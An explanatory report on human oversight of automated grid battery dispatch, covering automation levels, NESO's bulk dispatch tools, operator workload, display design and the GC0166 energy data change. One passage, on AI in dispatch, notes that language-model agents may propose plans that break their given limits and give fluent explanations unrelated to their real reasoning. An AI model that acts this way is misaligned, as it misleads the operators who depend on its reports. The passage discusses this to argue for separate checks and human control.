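# Human oversight of automated energy storage: displays, manual overrides and records in grid operation

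## How battery dispatch is automated and where people come in

Grid batteries are large banks of cells, most of them lithium-ion, that take electricity from the network when it is plentiful and return it when it is scarce. Dispatch means deciding how much power each unit delivers or absorbs, and when, and sending it those instructions. Software now does most of that work for batteries, while people in control rooms watch the results, correct them and are accountable for them. Human oversight covers the means they have to do this.

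Large battery fleets are recent. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) had about 500 MW of batteries in its area in 2020 and 13,000 MW by December 2024, according to its *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025). Drake's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (2026) put the Texas total at 18,795 MW in March 2026. Most large Californian batteries can run at full output for up to four hours. They charge around midday, when solar power is cheap, and sell power in the evening.

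That pattern makes a battery harder to oversee than a gas plant. A gas plant with fuel can run at five o'clock and again at seven, but a battery that discharges at five may have nothing left at seven. An operator judging a command therefore also has to think about the hours after it.

### Power, energy and reserve

Power, in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a battery delivers or absorbs electricity. Energy, in megawatt-hours (MWh), is power multiplied by time, so 20 MW for one hour delivers 20 MWh. Some energy is lost during charging. *Overview of SDP Solution for Battery Units* (2025), from SEMO, the market operator for the island of Ireland, gives the example of a battery with 90% efficiency that charges at 10 MW for an hour and adds 9 MWh to its stored energy. A setpoint is the power level that a controller has to hold. Operators usually write discharging as a positive number and charging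 as a negative one, so a setpoint of −30 MW is an instruction to charge at 30 MW.

State of charge is the energy stored in a battery as a share of its usable capacity, though some system operators express it in MWh. No instrument measures it directly. Nguyen, Byrne and colleagues (2023) explain in *Energy Storage Management Systems* that software estimates it from measurements such as voltage and current, and that simple models can produce large errors. In *CAISO BESS Update*, Lamb (2025) listed the accuracy of these estimates as one of the Californian operator's continuing difficulties, because charging and discharging are not linear.

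Dispatch depends on forecasts of things such as demand, wind output and price. Reserve is capacity a unit keeps free so it can raise or lower its power when a forecast is wrong or a power station trips. A battery needs spare MW to do this and enough MWh to sustain it. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Great Britain's grid, buys several automatic services of this kind. NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)* requires a battery to sustain delivery for 15, 30 or 60 minutes, depending on the service.

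Pumped storage does a similar job by pumping water to an upper reservoir and later releasing it through turbines. The reservoir level shows directly how much energy is left. SEMO notes that pumped units in the Irish market cannot control how much power they draw while pumping, whereas a battery can hold any level in its charging range. Parts of the Irish market software were hard-coded for pumped storage, so batteries had to register as multi-fuel generators, and engineers could not instruct them to charge or see their state of charge in the scheduling tools. The changes SEMO described in November 2025 were meant to remove both limits.

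### One command, down and back

Suppose an Irish battery is charging at 30 MW, and the company running it, known as the asset operator, has sold 30 MW of output for the hour from five o'clock. Asset operators often hire an optimiser, a firm whose software compares forecast prices across the day and picks the hours to charge and sell. The asset operator sends the resulting plan to the system operator, which keeps the whole grid in balance in real time.

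Under SEMO's design, market software can turn the plan into a dispatch instruction automatically. An engineer in the control centre reviews and approves the instruction, which then goes out through an electronic logger. Engineers can also write or amend instructions by hand. It is slightly unclear whether the review is required, because SEMO writes in one passage that the system operators "will" review and approve the instructions and in another that they "may".

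The instruction reaches the battery site's energy management system, the software that turns schedules and instructions into setpoints. System operators use the same name for their grid-wide control software. Irish batteries ramp at no more than 10 MW a minute, so the swing from −30 MW to +30 MW takes at least six minutes.

The setpoint then passes to the inverter, which converts the battery's direct current into the grid's alternating current. The inverter's controller selects charging, discharging or standby and drives the electronic switches to match. While delivering power, the inverter exchanges data with the battery management system, which protects the cells. If voltage, current or temperature exceeds a limit, the battery management system disconnects the affected module, even if an engineer approved the command that caused the problem.

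Measurements travel the other way, starting with the battery management system, which records voltages, currents and temperatures, estimates state of charge and health, and sends this data to the site's energy management system. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that gathers measurements from equipment and sends it commands, carries some of this data to the control rooms. In Texas, each battery reports its state of charge, the minimum and maximum charge it may reach, the most power it can currently charge or discharge, its status and its actual output (Ragsdale, 2025, *Real-Time Co-Optimization + Batteries*).

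The Texas dispatch software uses those figures to set the next command. It will not take a battery outside its reported minimum and maximum, and it checks that enough energy remains to sustain whatever it awards. An estimate that is too high can therefore produce an instruction that looks feasible in the control room but that the battery cannot carry out. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a battery can also reach its temperature limit long before it is empty. The asset operator pays for failures of this sort, since the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, imposes a charge when a battery strays from its setpoint by more than a tolerance of 3% or 3 MW.

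### Timescales and methods

Protection and frequency response act fastest, and both follow fixed rules. Protection disconnects equipment when a measurement crosses a threshold. Frequency response changes a battery's output when the grid's frequency drifts from its target, which is 50 Hz in Europe. For the two fastest British services, NESO requires a battery to start responding within half a second and reach full delivery within one second. The slower Dynamic Regulation service allows two seconds to start and ten to reach full delivery. The inverter usually follows a droop setting, which fixes how much power it adds or removes for a given change in frequency from the target.

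Nobody in a control room can step in at that speed, so people control this layer by choosing its settings beforehand. Those settings can be wrong. Lamb reported that droop calculations were inconsistent across many Californian batteries and warned that faulty response logic can itself cause a disturbance. Settings also affect the slower layers. The Irish system operators keep batteries at a response threshold of roughly 0.1 Hz, partly because a much tighter threshold would continually change the batteries' state of charge and might make their trading plans impossible to follow.

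Slower than this is regulation, in which the system operator's computers send small corrections, every four seconds in California. Market dispatch follows at intervals of minutes, and it rests on mathematical optimisation: a program searches for the set of power levels that gives the lowest cost, or the highest revenue, without breaking any constraint. For a battery the central constraint links one interval to the next. With losses counted on charging, it reads:

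*stored energy at the end = stored energy at the start + efficiency × energy charged − energy discharged*

The result must stay between the battery's minimum and maximum. Since 5 December 2025, ERCOT has run such an optimisation every five minutes for energy and reserves together. According to Drake, the calculation compares the value of using each available megawatt as energy with the value of holding it as reserve. The Irish scheduling software cannot yet optimise batteries this way, which SEMO attributes to limits in the vendor's system. By default, it follows the asset operators' plans instead.

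California's day-ahead market optimises battery schedules over 24 hours, its 15-minute market over up to two hours and its 5-minute market over 65 minutes. In each run of the two real-time markets, only one interval is financially binding and the rest are advisory. CAISO says that because these runs cover such a short period, the software may discharge batteries when prices jump early in the day and leave them low for the evening peak. In the summer of 2022, on days when the day-ahead run showed a shortfall, market operators could choose "critical hours" for which the software would preserve charge. That tool expired in September 2023, but operators can still use an exceptional dispatch, an instruction from outside the normal market run, to order a battery to hold its charge. The payment takes account of the sales the battery forgoes.

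Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past data, normally supplies estimates to the rule or optimisation that sets a battery's commands, rather than setting them itself. Nguyen and colleagues mention data-driven methods, which include machine learning, for estimating battery health and diagnosing faults that are hard to detect, such as a short circuit inside a cell. Machine learning is also commonly used to forecast demand, weather and prices. A command that looks odd to an operator may therefore come from a sound calculation based on a bad forecast.

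### Two control rooms

The system operator's control room keeps the grid secure and in balance. In Great Britain, three teams share this work (NESO, 2026). The strategy team plans from 24 hours to four hours ahead, the transmission team monitors flows, faults and voltages, and the energy team manages frequency and issues instructions. The energy team recently gained an extra engineer's post for batteries. Its engineers work with dispatch advice, which is the set of instructions an optimiser proposes before a person or program issues them. Software sends many of the resulting battery instructions in bulk.

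The asset operator's control room runs one battery or a portfolio of them to earn revenue within the equipment's limits. Skill at this appears to matter a good deal. ESS News' *Gridmatic study shows big gap in grid-scale battery performance in California* (2026) reports that performance varies widely among Californian batteries, which the study attributes to bidding strategy and operational execution as well as to location and market conditions. Gridmatic sells optimisation, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. In Britain, NESO's *Technology Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026) defines two functions on the asset side, which can be in different places. A Trading Agent submits plans and prices, and a Control Point receives instructions and reports the unit's current limits.

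The asset operator and the system operator each have information the other lacks. The asset operator sees cell temperatures, battery health and its own contracts, while the system operator receives only a summary of these. NESO long relied on a "30-minute rule" to judge how much it could ask of a battery. A change to the Grid Code, with a deadline of 5 November 2026, requires asset operators to declare the MWh available for instructions. The system operator sees the state of the whole network and the offers of competing units. When market participants asked in June 2025 for more information about network constraints, NESO replied in *Answers to your questions* that it already shared day-ahead data and would expect an industry consultation before sharing more.

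System operators and asset operators also have different powers to override. In exceptional circumstances, the Irish system operators can take direct control of a battery's output through their grid energy management system, and the setpoint they send replaces any instruction from the logger. An asset operator can revise its plan until the market's deadline, or declare the unit unavailable if it cannot respond. In California, the asset operator can also set upper and lower limits on the stored energy for the day. In Ireland, it may not charge the battery at more than 1 MW without an instruction.

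The two aims can conflict on a winter evening, when high prices lead every asset operator to plan to discharge at full power. If they all do, no battery has room to increase its output should a power station fail. SEMO accepts that engineers may then hold batteries below their planned output to restore that margin. On screen, the asset operator sees a profitable plan cut short, and the energy left in the battery may disrupt the operator's plans for later in the day.

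### Display, override and record

Oversight in either room depends on displays, manual overrides and records. The display shows operators what the automation is about to do and whether the battery can do it, early enough for them to act. The Irish design, for example, shows engineers each battery's projected state of charge under its submitted plan.

A manual override is a human command that replaces, limits or blocks what the automation would do. It is meant for cases where the software has wrong data, or where its planning horizon or objective leaves out something the operator knows about. It is useful only in the slower control layers, where the operator has time to act.

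The record is for people who were not present. Measurements are stored in a historian, a database of time-stamped readings. A diagram of a battery site's controls in IEEE Electrification Magazine (2021) shows the historian in the operations centre. An audit trail adds who or what made each decision, the information used, and what followed. For example, measurements might show that a battery stopped discharging at 17:40, but an investigator would need the commands and alarms from the same minute to tell whether an engineer, the optimiser or the battery management system had stopped it.

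## Dividing decisions between operators and the automation

Displays and overrides only help with decisions that people still make, so a control room first has to settle which decisions those are. It has four main choices for battery commands. A person can approve each command individually or approve a batch together. People can instead set limits, such as a minimum state of charge, and let the software act freely within them. The software can also run unattended and alert someone only when something unusual happens. A control room can choose differently for each kind of command.

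### Stages and levels of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual vocabulary for dividing decisions between operators and automation. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In battery dispatch, SCADA gathers the measurements, forecasting programs analyse them, an optimiser selects the units and an electronic link delivers the instructions. A control room could leave the selection to an engineer and automate the other three stages almost completely.

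The scale for the selection stage has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself. It always informs people afterwards at level 7, only if they ask at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores people altogether.

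Approving commands one at a time and approving them in a batch are both level 5, although checking 200 commands is a very different job from checking one. Software that acts within set limits works at level 7 or above for each command, because the human decision was made earlier, when someone chose the limits. Alerting people only to exceptions is usually level 9, and it works only if the alarm rules cover the failure. For instance, if a battery's state of charge is overestimated, there may be no alarm until the battery runs short.

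Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging a design first by its effects on operators, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. In their air traffic control example, they would heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information but stop at level 4 for risky decisions. Battery dispatch involves both lower-risk and higher-risk decisions. One wrong 20 MW instruction mostly costs money, but a wrong total for a whole fleet can push the grid's frequency off target.

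### What each timescale permits

When an action takes less than a second, people can only decide on it in advance, as with frequency response. An intertrip automatically disconnects a generator after a network fault. NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025) describes one planned for East Anglia that disconnects units within 200 milliseconds if someone has armed them beforehand. Arming is the human decision, and it lets engineers run circuits closer to their limits before a fault. Engineers can also disarm and rearm the automatic frequency services.

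When a decision must be made within seconds, a person can approve a batch of instructions but has no time to examine it. Britain's "fast dispatch" tool, which NESO introduced in March 2024 for immediate corrections to frequency, finds a set of battery instructions in under ten seconds. An engineer who spent five minutes reviewing them would delay the correction too long for the tool to serve its purpose.

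At intervals of minutes, all four choices are possible in principle. An engineer can change the total, remove a unit that looks wrong and then send the rest. Individual approval works best when there is half an hour or more, as with an order to start a gas plant that needs long notice or to hold a battery's charge for the evening. These commands are few and their effects last for hours.

Limits suit the asset operator, whose optimiser may revise its trades throughout the day. The operator might let it trade freely as long as the battery stays between 10% and 90% charged and completes no more than two full cycles a day. The operator's control room staff then need to keep checking whether the limits still make sense, for example when a cooling fault means the battery should run at lower power.

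### The workload of approving every command

Individual approval also takes staff time. NESO's control room took over 200,000 actions to balance the system in June 2026, according to Dyke (2026), in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. June has 43,200 minutes, so this is about 4.6 actions a minute. If an engineer spent 30 seconds reviewing each one, the work would be:

*4.6 actions a minute × 0.5 minutes = 2.3 people, reviewing without pause*

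Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half people on 37-hour weeks. Review would therefore need ten or eleven engineers, before allowing for leave, breaks and training. This figure covers every type of unit, so batteries account for only part of it. It is also an average, and a busy evening period with three times as many actions would occupy about seven people at once.

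Thirty seconds is an assumption, but it can be compared with a figure from the same control room. *Balancing Mechanism System Updates*, from National Grid ESO (now NESO), describes a change in late 2023 that cut the time to issue one instruction to a battery or small unit from 30 seconds to 10. The company expected this to raise the possible number of instructions from 100 to 300 a day. In both cases, issuing the instructions would take 50 minutes a day, not including any time to check whether they were sensible. By comparison, June 2026 averaged about 6,700 actions a day.

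Delay is a bigger obstacle than cost to having engineers approve each battery command individually. If the grid needs another 500 MW and the software proposes 25 batteries at 20 MW each, one engineer spending 30 seconds on each would take twelve and a half minutes, and the need may have changed by then. A large system operator could afford ten more engineers to shorten the wait, but the commands depend on each other. If one reviewer rejects a battery, somebody has to find its 20 MW elsewhere, which may change what the other reviewers should approve.

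### From zone targets to bulk instructions in Great Britain

NESO corrects imbalances largely through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which power stations, batteries and other participants offer prices for moving up or down from their plans. For years it has used the Legacy Dispatch Algorithm to advise on these moves. NESO explained in September 2024 that the algorithm calculates an output for every unit, choosing the cheapest combination that balances supply and demand, respects network limits and keeps enough frequency response available. It then adds up the results by zone and gives engineers a target for each one.

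A zone here is a group of units for dispatch purposes, not necessarily a geographic area. Batteries and small units each have their own zone. NESO describes zones as a way to manage the workload of issuing instructions one at a time. Participants have asked whether zones are still needed. One argued in November 2024 that automated tools had made the split between batteries and small units arbitrary, and that prices could be higher in one zone than the other. NESO plans to replace zones in September 2027 with areas of responsibility, which would let it move work between desks as conditions change.

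Engineers adjusted the algorithm's targets by hand, and NESO said this made it difficult to predict how much improved advice would change the use of batteries. Before a change planned for October 2024, the algorithm gave no target for the battery zone, so engineers had to estimate one themselves, which NESO acknowledged could be challenging. The engineers then had to instruct each battery separately.

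The Open Balancing Platform changed that last step. National Grid ESO (2023) launched it in December 2023 with a bulk dispatch tool that lets engineers choose from an optimised list of units and send hundreds of instructions by pressing one button. An engineer can set the total output for the battery zone, and the software allocates it among the units. For example, the legacy algorithm might put battery A at 40 MW, B at 30 MW and C at 10 MW to meet a zone target of 80 MW. If demand is climbing faster than forecast, an engineer might raise the target to 100 MW. The platform then runs a second optimisation across the zone, which might choose A and D at 50 MW each.

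In one example from NESO, work that took 600 clicks on the old systems took seven on the new platform. Dyke reports that the volume of battery dispatch has risen by more than 1,000% since the launch. Part of that rise is due to other changes, such as the growth of the battery fleet and the better advice for the battery zone.

Since October 2025, engineers have also been able to send a batch more manually, by selecting several units from a price stack (a list running from cheapest to most expensive) and letting the platform create and send the instructions. NESO's *DI19 Closure Report* (2025) presents this as an alternative to the optimisers, which at that point still left out wind farms and pumped storage. Execution is as automated as in bulk dispatch, but selection is much less so, because an engineer chooses the units from the sorted list.

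### The battery desk

Even with automation on this scale, NESO added a battery post to its energy team. The post is for an assistant balancing engineer, who works alongside the assistants for the north and south, and was intended to make it less common for cheaper batteries to go unused. In November 2024 NESO said that some of the new engineers were still training and that it was staffing the desk when it was most needed, which in winter is during the morning rise in demand and the evening peak. It left open whether the desk would eventually run all day and night or for extended 12-hour days.

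The bulk tool cut 600 clicks to seven, which makes it practical to use far more batteries. NESO added an engineer because somebody has to set a sensible target for them, watch how much energy they have left and deal with the ones that reject instructions. A specialist can also learn how particular batteries behave. NESO has since begun a review of roles and responsibilities across the whole control room, so the division into desks may change again.

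### What the national optimiser changes

The National Dispatch Optimiser is NESO's replacement for the legacy algorithm. Every five minutes it calculates a solution for the whole of Great Britain that covers energy and mandatory frequency response together and accounts for network limits. NESO expects it to handle batteries and other flexible units better than the old software. It still totals its results by zone, however, so in its present form it gives the engineer a better figure but does not change who approves it.

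People also supply some of its inputs. NESO said in November 2025 that engineers manually enter the operating plan's decisions about which power stations will connect and disconnect. An error in these entries would affect the advice for every zone, including those made up entirely of batteries.

The new optimiser's status has been easy to misread because NESO called it live before it had replaced the older software. NESO's *DI19 Closure Report* (2025) described it as "live in the control room" in autumn 2025, when engineers were only observing it and a correction to its input data was still outstanding. NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026) again listed it as live in March, but noted that it was running in parallel with the software it would replace. Further comparisons between the two, meant to help the control room adopt the new optimiser, had been delayed. NESO's *Balancing Programme*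 (2026) attributes the delay to missing input data from the older system and to the priority of other work.

In May 2026 NESO listed national optimisation among the platform's functions. It used the same entry for December 2025, before the parallel run had finished, so the listing does not prove that the legacy algorithm has stopped setting targets. The older system still carried the electronic links to participants. NESO had planned to move the links to the new platform between April and June 2026 but postponed this until later in the year.

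| Tool | What the engineer decides | What the software decides | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk dispatch optimiser | Target for the zone, and whether to send | Which units, and how much from each | In use since December 2023 |
| Fast dispatch | Whether to send a rapid correction | Which batteries, and how much from each | In use since March 2024 |
| Price-stack dispatch | Which units to use | Price order, and the instructions to send | Available for all units by July 2026 |
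| National optimiser | Whether to follow or adjust the advice | Advised output for each unit, added up by zone | Parallel run in March 2026 |
| Optimisation within a constraint | The network limit and the units involved | The cheapest combination | Rescheduled in March 2026 for April to June |

Engineers also do not necessarily use the platform just because it is available. NESO told its engineers at the start to make it their first choice for small units and batteries. More than two years later, in its report on the weeks to 10 March 2026, NESO described the ability to dispatch from all zones as a significant step in its "pursuit of control room adoption".

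### Tools that propose and agents that act

Other AI tools leave more of the selection to people. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn et al., 2024) describes GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch system operator TenneT that searches for ways to reconnect lines inside substations so that power flows around an expected overload. The tool offers operators several options with different trade-offs, which puts it at about level 3, and operators can reject them all. This works because the planning takes place the day before, when operators have time to compare the options.

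NESO is also exploring AI for dispatch. In September 2025 it began working with Tapestry, an energy project within Alphabet's innovation lab (Latief, 2025, *UK’s NESO partners with Alphabet’s Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project*). The work is part of NESO's Volta programme, which NESO still described as longer-term research in July 2026. Another NESO project is developing explainable optimisation, which is meant to increase engineers' trust in recommendations and speed up their decisions. Explanations would be more useful if they also helped engineers notice wrong recommendations.

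Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can be used at any of the four stages. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's system operator would pilot Genie, a generative AI product from the software company OATI, at the analysis stage, to go through equipment outage reports that engineers had been reading by hand. If Genie's summary leaves something out, an engineer can still open the original report, but is likely to do so only if they have a reason to doubt the summary.

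Some researchers propose automating much more. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that finds violations of network limits and plans how to remove them by operating switches, using batteries and cutting demand. A conventional power-flow program calculates the effects, and another agent tests the plan in a simulated copy of the network, where it can undo harmful steps. The researchers tried the system on standard test networks, which are much smaller and simpler than a national grid.

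A language model needs different supervision from an optimiser. An optimiser's solution respects every limit in its equations, so its errors usually come from wrong data or a missing limit. A language model can propose a plan that breaks a limit it was given, which is why Zhang and colleagues need the separate check. It may also give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached the plan. But it can use information that is hard to put into equations, such as a site engineer's note about a noisy transformer. For now, it is more cautious to have the language model find and summarise such information and to leave the choice of setpoints to an optimiser and a person.

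### How much control a batch leaves

One argument for wider automation is consistency. Battery owners had complained that engineers might favour the large power stations they knew well. Bukhsh presented the bulk dispatch optimiser as an answer to this complaint, telling the trade journal Utility Week, "We have taken out that human element." He added that the optimiser's code would be public, so owners could check its results. By NESO's own estimate, bulk dispatch for batteries and small units brings a benefit of £66 million a year.

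Outages of the balancing software also indicate the value of automation. When it was unavailable, engineers had to dispatch by telephone, which is impractical for large numbers of small units. NESO estimated the cost of a two-hour outage at £700,000. That cost also reflects how little of the work engineers can do manually once the fleet has grown to suit the software.

Critics can counter that the engineer's approval of a batch is a formality. An engineer who spends 30 seconds on 200 instructions has 0.15 seconds for each. The engineer cannot recalculate the solution and usually has no independent information to check it against, so approving it is the easy course. If the batch later proves faulty, the engineer may still take the blame. Elish (2019) called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

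There is some evidence that faults can go unnoticed in this way. Before introducing its new measure of the energy available from batteries, NESO tested it on two days of data from 19 units. The values submitted by asset operators overstated what the batteries could deliver, because some of that energy was already committed to other services, so NESO changed its method. An engineer reviewing a bulk instruction would have had little chance of spotting the problem, since every battery on the list would have looked able to deliver.

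The automation's objective can also be wrong. When NESO instructs a battery behind a congested part of the network to charge, the battery's owner may sell the stored energy for a later hour, and NESO then pays to hold it back again. Each action can be the cheapest available at the time. NESO attributes more than £58 million in costs to its current practice of dispatching such batteries in price order. One remedy it is considering is to use generators before batteries in these places. People have to make that choice as a matter of policy, because operators would not see the pattern by approving individual batches more carefully.

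Grid security depends mainly on the batch's total size, its timing and the parts of the network it affects, all of which an engineer can judge in half a minute. The criticism therefore goes too far if it treats the choice of individual batteries as the most important decision. Batch approval gives engineers real control over the batch as long as they can change the target, leave out units and see the effect. It gives them almost no control over errors in a single battery's data, so other checks have to catch those.

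Operators could approve most commands in batches and individually review those that look unusual, such as a battery switching between charging and discharging twice in ten minutes. If software flagged 5% of June's actions, reviewing them for 30 seconds each would take about 12% of one person's time. The flagging rules would have to use different data from the optimiser, or both would miss the same faults.

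## Designing the operator's displays

An engineer with half a minute to check a batch of battery instructions can judge only what is on the screen. Displays designed for power stations mainly show megawatts. They leave out how long a battery can sustain that power, which often determines whether an instruction makes sense.

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. *The Use of Eye Tracking as a Measure of Situation Awareness* (Gooris, Peres and colleagues, 2022) describes three levels, following a model by the engineer Mica Endsley. A person perceives the relevant facts, then comprehends what they mean together, then projects what is likely to follow. An operator might perceive that a battery is 40% charged and discharging at 50 MW, comprehend that it has 36 minutes left, and project that it will stop before the evening peak is over. Operators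 can do this arithmetic in their heads for one battery, but not for 200, so the display should do it.

### What a 50 MW reading leaves out

Consider a 50 MW, 100 MWh battery that is 40% charged at five o'clock. Its owner never lets it fall below 10%. Ignoring losses, the energy it can deliver is:

*(40% − 10%) × 100 MWh = 30 MWh*

*30 MWh ÷ 50 MW = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes at full power*

A power-only display would show 50 MW available. It would show the same figure for a full battery, which could run for 108 minutes.

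The 30 MWh may not all be available either. If the owner has sold a frequency response service that requires 10 MWh in reserve, 20 MWh remains for other instructions, enough for 24 minutes. If the estimated state of charge could be wrong by five percentage points either way, the battery has between 25 and 35 MWh above its floor, before subtracting any energy reserved for commitments.

A single "available" figure cannot cover both charging and discharging, so charging needs a separate calculation. With a ceiling of 90%, this battery has room for another 50 MWh. At the 90% charging efficiency used earlier, storing that much would draw about 56 MWh from the grid and take 67 minutes at full power.

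| Item | What the display might show at 17:00 | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Present state of charge | 40%, give or take 5 points | Treating an estimate as exact |
| Projected state of charge | Reaches the 10% floor at 17:36 at full power | Using the battery too early |
| Deliverable energy | 30 MWh above the floor | Assuming 50 MW will last |
| Commitments | 10 MWh held for frequency response | Using the same energy twice |
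| Forecast | Shortfall of 20 MW from 18:00, likely range 10 to 40 MW | Planning only for the central figure |
| Reason for the advice | Cheapest unit with enough energy | Approving or rejecting without grounds |
| Control mode | Following market instructions, with frequency response on | Sending a command that another controller will replace |
| Data age and quality | Received 4 seconds ago, valid | Acting on a frozen reading |

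The forecast range matters because the uncommitted 20 MWh would exactly cover a 20 MW shortfall lasting an hour, but a 40 MW shortfall would use it up by half past six. Showing the range as a shaded band, rather than a single forecast line, would alert the engineer to this risk and prompt them to have another unit ready.

Old data can be just as misleading. Suppose the communications link fails while the battery is discharging at 50 MW. Twelve minutes later the battery has delivered 10 MWh, a third of the energy it had above its floor, but the screen still shows the last charge level it received, 40%. A display could grey out a value older than a set limit and show its age. It should also distinguish measurements from estimates, manual entries and defaults. In a NESO workgroup paper on its new battery data, the values revert to a default at 11:00 each day. On screen, that default could easily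 look like a value the asset operator had just declared.

A battery's control mode identifies the person or program currently setting its output. A battery charging at 10 MW might be following its owner's plan, carrying out an instruction or responding to high grid frequency. The engineer needs to act differently in each case, even though the power reading is the same. The display should therefore show the mode beside the setpoint, along with any manual limit still in force from an earlier shift.

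The display can explain its advice briefly, for example by giving the network or energy limit that ruled out the next cheapest battery and the extra cost of choosing a different one. NESO has given its engineers a monitor that makes it easier to see when they have passed over a cheaper unit, and according to NESO's *Skip rates* it is refining the tool in response to their feedback. An engineer who sees such a warning still needs to know whether the cheaper battery could have been used or had, for example, only 4 MWh left. Whether explanations lead operators to trust advice too much needs to be tested separately.

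### Britain's 30-minute rule

Britain's control room worked for years without most of this information. Asset operators declared a Maximum Export Limit and a Maximum Import Limit, which are supposed to be the most power a unit can send out or take in. For batteries, NESO asked for the power they could sustain for 30 minutes (previously 15 minutes), which gave engineers an indirect measure of stored energy, in megawatts.

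The rule gives odd results for the battery above. Its 30 MWh is enough energy to supply 60 MW for half an hour, so its owner would declare the full 50 MW. Engineers would know that the power would last 30 minutes but not that it would end after 36. They would also have no way to tell that the battery could instead supply 15 MW for two hours. Once only 10 MWh was left, the owner would have to declare 20 MW, although the battery could still produce 50 MW for 12 minutes.

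National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, said in *Dispatch Transparency Event Q&A* that the lack of live data on state of charge had no significant effect on the use of batteries at the time, because of the 15-minute rule. As the fleet grew, the energy regulator took a different view. Ofgem's *Grid Code (GC) GC0166* (2025) says that the 30-minute rule limited how the control room used batteries, and that NESO also had poor information about battery operators' intentions when planning a day ahead.

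The Grid Code already contained two measures of deliverable energy, Maximum Delivery Volume and Maximum Delivery Period. NESO explained that these did not suit storage because they did not account for units that both import and export.

### What GC0166 adds

GC0166 is the change to the Grid Code that replaces the rule. It introduces three quantities, all in MWh:

- Maximum Delivery Offer (MDO) is the energy a unit has available for instructions to export more or import less.
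- Maximum Delivery Bid (MDB) is the energy it has available for instructions to export less or import more.
- Future State of Energy (FSoE) is an estimated profile of the energy in the battery at a series of future times. NESO calculates it from data that the asset operator submits.

MDO and MDB are for immediate dispatch, within a 90-minute window, and FSoE is for scheduling beyond that. A unit that can sustain an instruction for all 90 minutes may declare a default value. The example battery would need 75 MWh to do so at full power, so it has to declare its real figure.

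NESO could have asked for the state of charge instead. Modo Energy, a market analysis firm, noted that the control room would then have to model each battery's efficiency, usable capacity and other characteristics itself. MDO and MDB leave that work to the company that knows the battery, but engineers then depend on that company's calculation. Showing the state of charge next to the declared energy would let software compare them and flag any battery whose figures are inconsistent.

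Declared energy can also change at short notice. Ofgem allows an asset operator to revise MDO or MDB after the normal deadline if the unit develops a fault, NESO sends it an instruction, a frequency event uses up all the energy held for a service, or the operator changes its plan for the period just after the window. The operator may not lower the figure to save energy for a better price. Ofgem treats both quantities as technical data and intends to monitor revisions with NESO. A note that the figure has just changed, with the reason, would help the engineer understand why a battery that looked suitable a minute ago has dropped out of the list.

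### Old and new figures side by side

GC0166 took almost three years from proposal to compliance deadline. The system operator proposed it in November 2023 and Ofgem approved it on 22 October 2025. By then the principle had wide support, but four of the seven respondents to the final consultation objected to the plan for introducing it. Ofgem shared their concern and wanted a roadmap with a clear end date and better guidance on how to submit the data.

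After the 19-unit trial, companies had to leave out energy held for other services, according to NESO's *GC0166 Proof of Concept (PoC)* (2026). This lowers the example battery's MDO from 30 MWh to 20 MWh. NESO planned a second two-day trial of this method, and a live test with fewer companies to see how quickly revised figures arrived.

NESO originally planned to introduce the data when it moved its electronic links to the Open Balancing Platform, but it later separated the two projects and added the data to its existing balancing system first. NESO's *Grid Code Development Forum* (2026) describes a plan to switch batteries over in groups of 500 MW between late June and 5 November, so that a problem with the data would affect only part of the fleet. NESO's *GC0166 goes live* reports that the first five units, belonging to four companies, were submitting data. NESO's web page on skip rates,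 which includes a consultation that opened on 29 October, still lists the transition as in progress and does not give the number of units.

The gradual change temporarily made the display problem harder. In June 2026 NESO said its older balancing system would continue to assume the 30-minute rule, while the new platform's optimisers worked with a mixture of batteries on old and new figures. Two identical batteries with 10 MWh left could then appear differently, one as 20 MW and the other as 50 MW with 10 MWh remaining. Unless the screen shows which rule applies to each, an engineer could reasonably conclude that the second battery is larger.

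It is too early to say how much the new data improves decisions. Ofgem expects NESO to carry out a review within 12 months of implementation, covering the data's effect on control room decisions, the accuracy of FSoE and the number of revisions.

### What operators look at under pressure

Better data helps operators little if they have to search for it. In the most relevant field study, *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (2022), Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues studied three operators over four days in the Australian Energy Market Operator's control room in Brisbane. The study concerns general grid operation rather than batteries. The operators' experience ranged from less than one year to nearly 30. Each worked at a desk with seven screens, about three metres wide.

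The researchers recorded five training sessions and four ordinary work sessions, each with two operators. They measured heart rate variability, which tends to fall as mental effort rises, and asked the operators to rate the demands of each task. One operator per session also wore eye-tracking glasses. In one training exercise, two lines failed and cut off power to a mine with people underground. Sparks on a main line then forced the operators to take it out of service, and a bushfire broke the last connection between Victoria and New South Wales.

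Operators' mental effort was higher during unexpected events. Some of that is unavoidable, but Afzal and colleagues also found causes in the design of the workspace. Operators had arranged their windows for normal work, so in an emergency they had to look back and forth between distant screens. The emergency procedures were Word documents, which they had to find by hand in folders of hundreds of files. They also had to keep telling each other what they were doing, because the system showed little of it. The researchers suggest combining some applications, linking related views and connecting alarms to visual cues and procedures.

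The study had three participants, which is enough to identify plausible problems but not to estimate how common they are. Only the least experienced operator took part in both the training and the ordinary work, so the comparison between the two depends largely on one person. The researchers also did not test a different layout. Still, searching through folders during an emergency obviously wastes time, and fixing that does not require a precise estimate of the harm.

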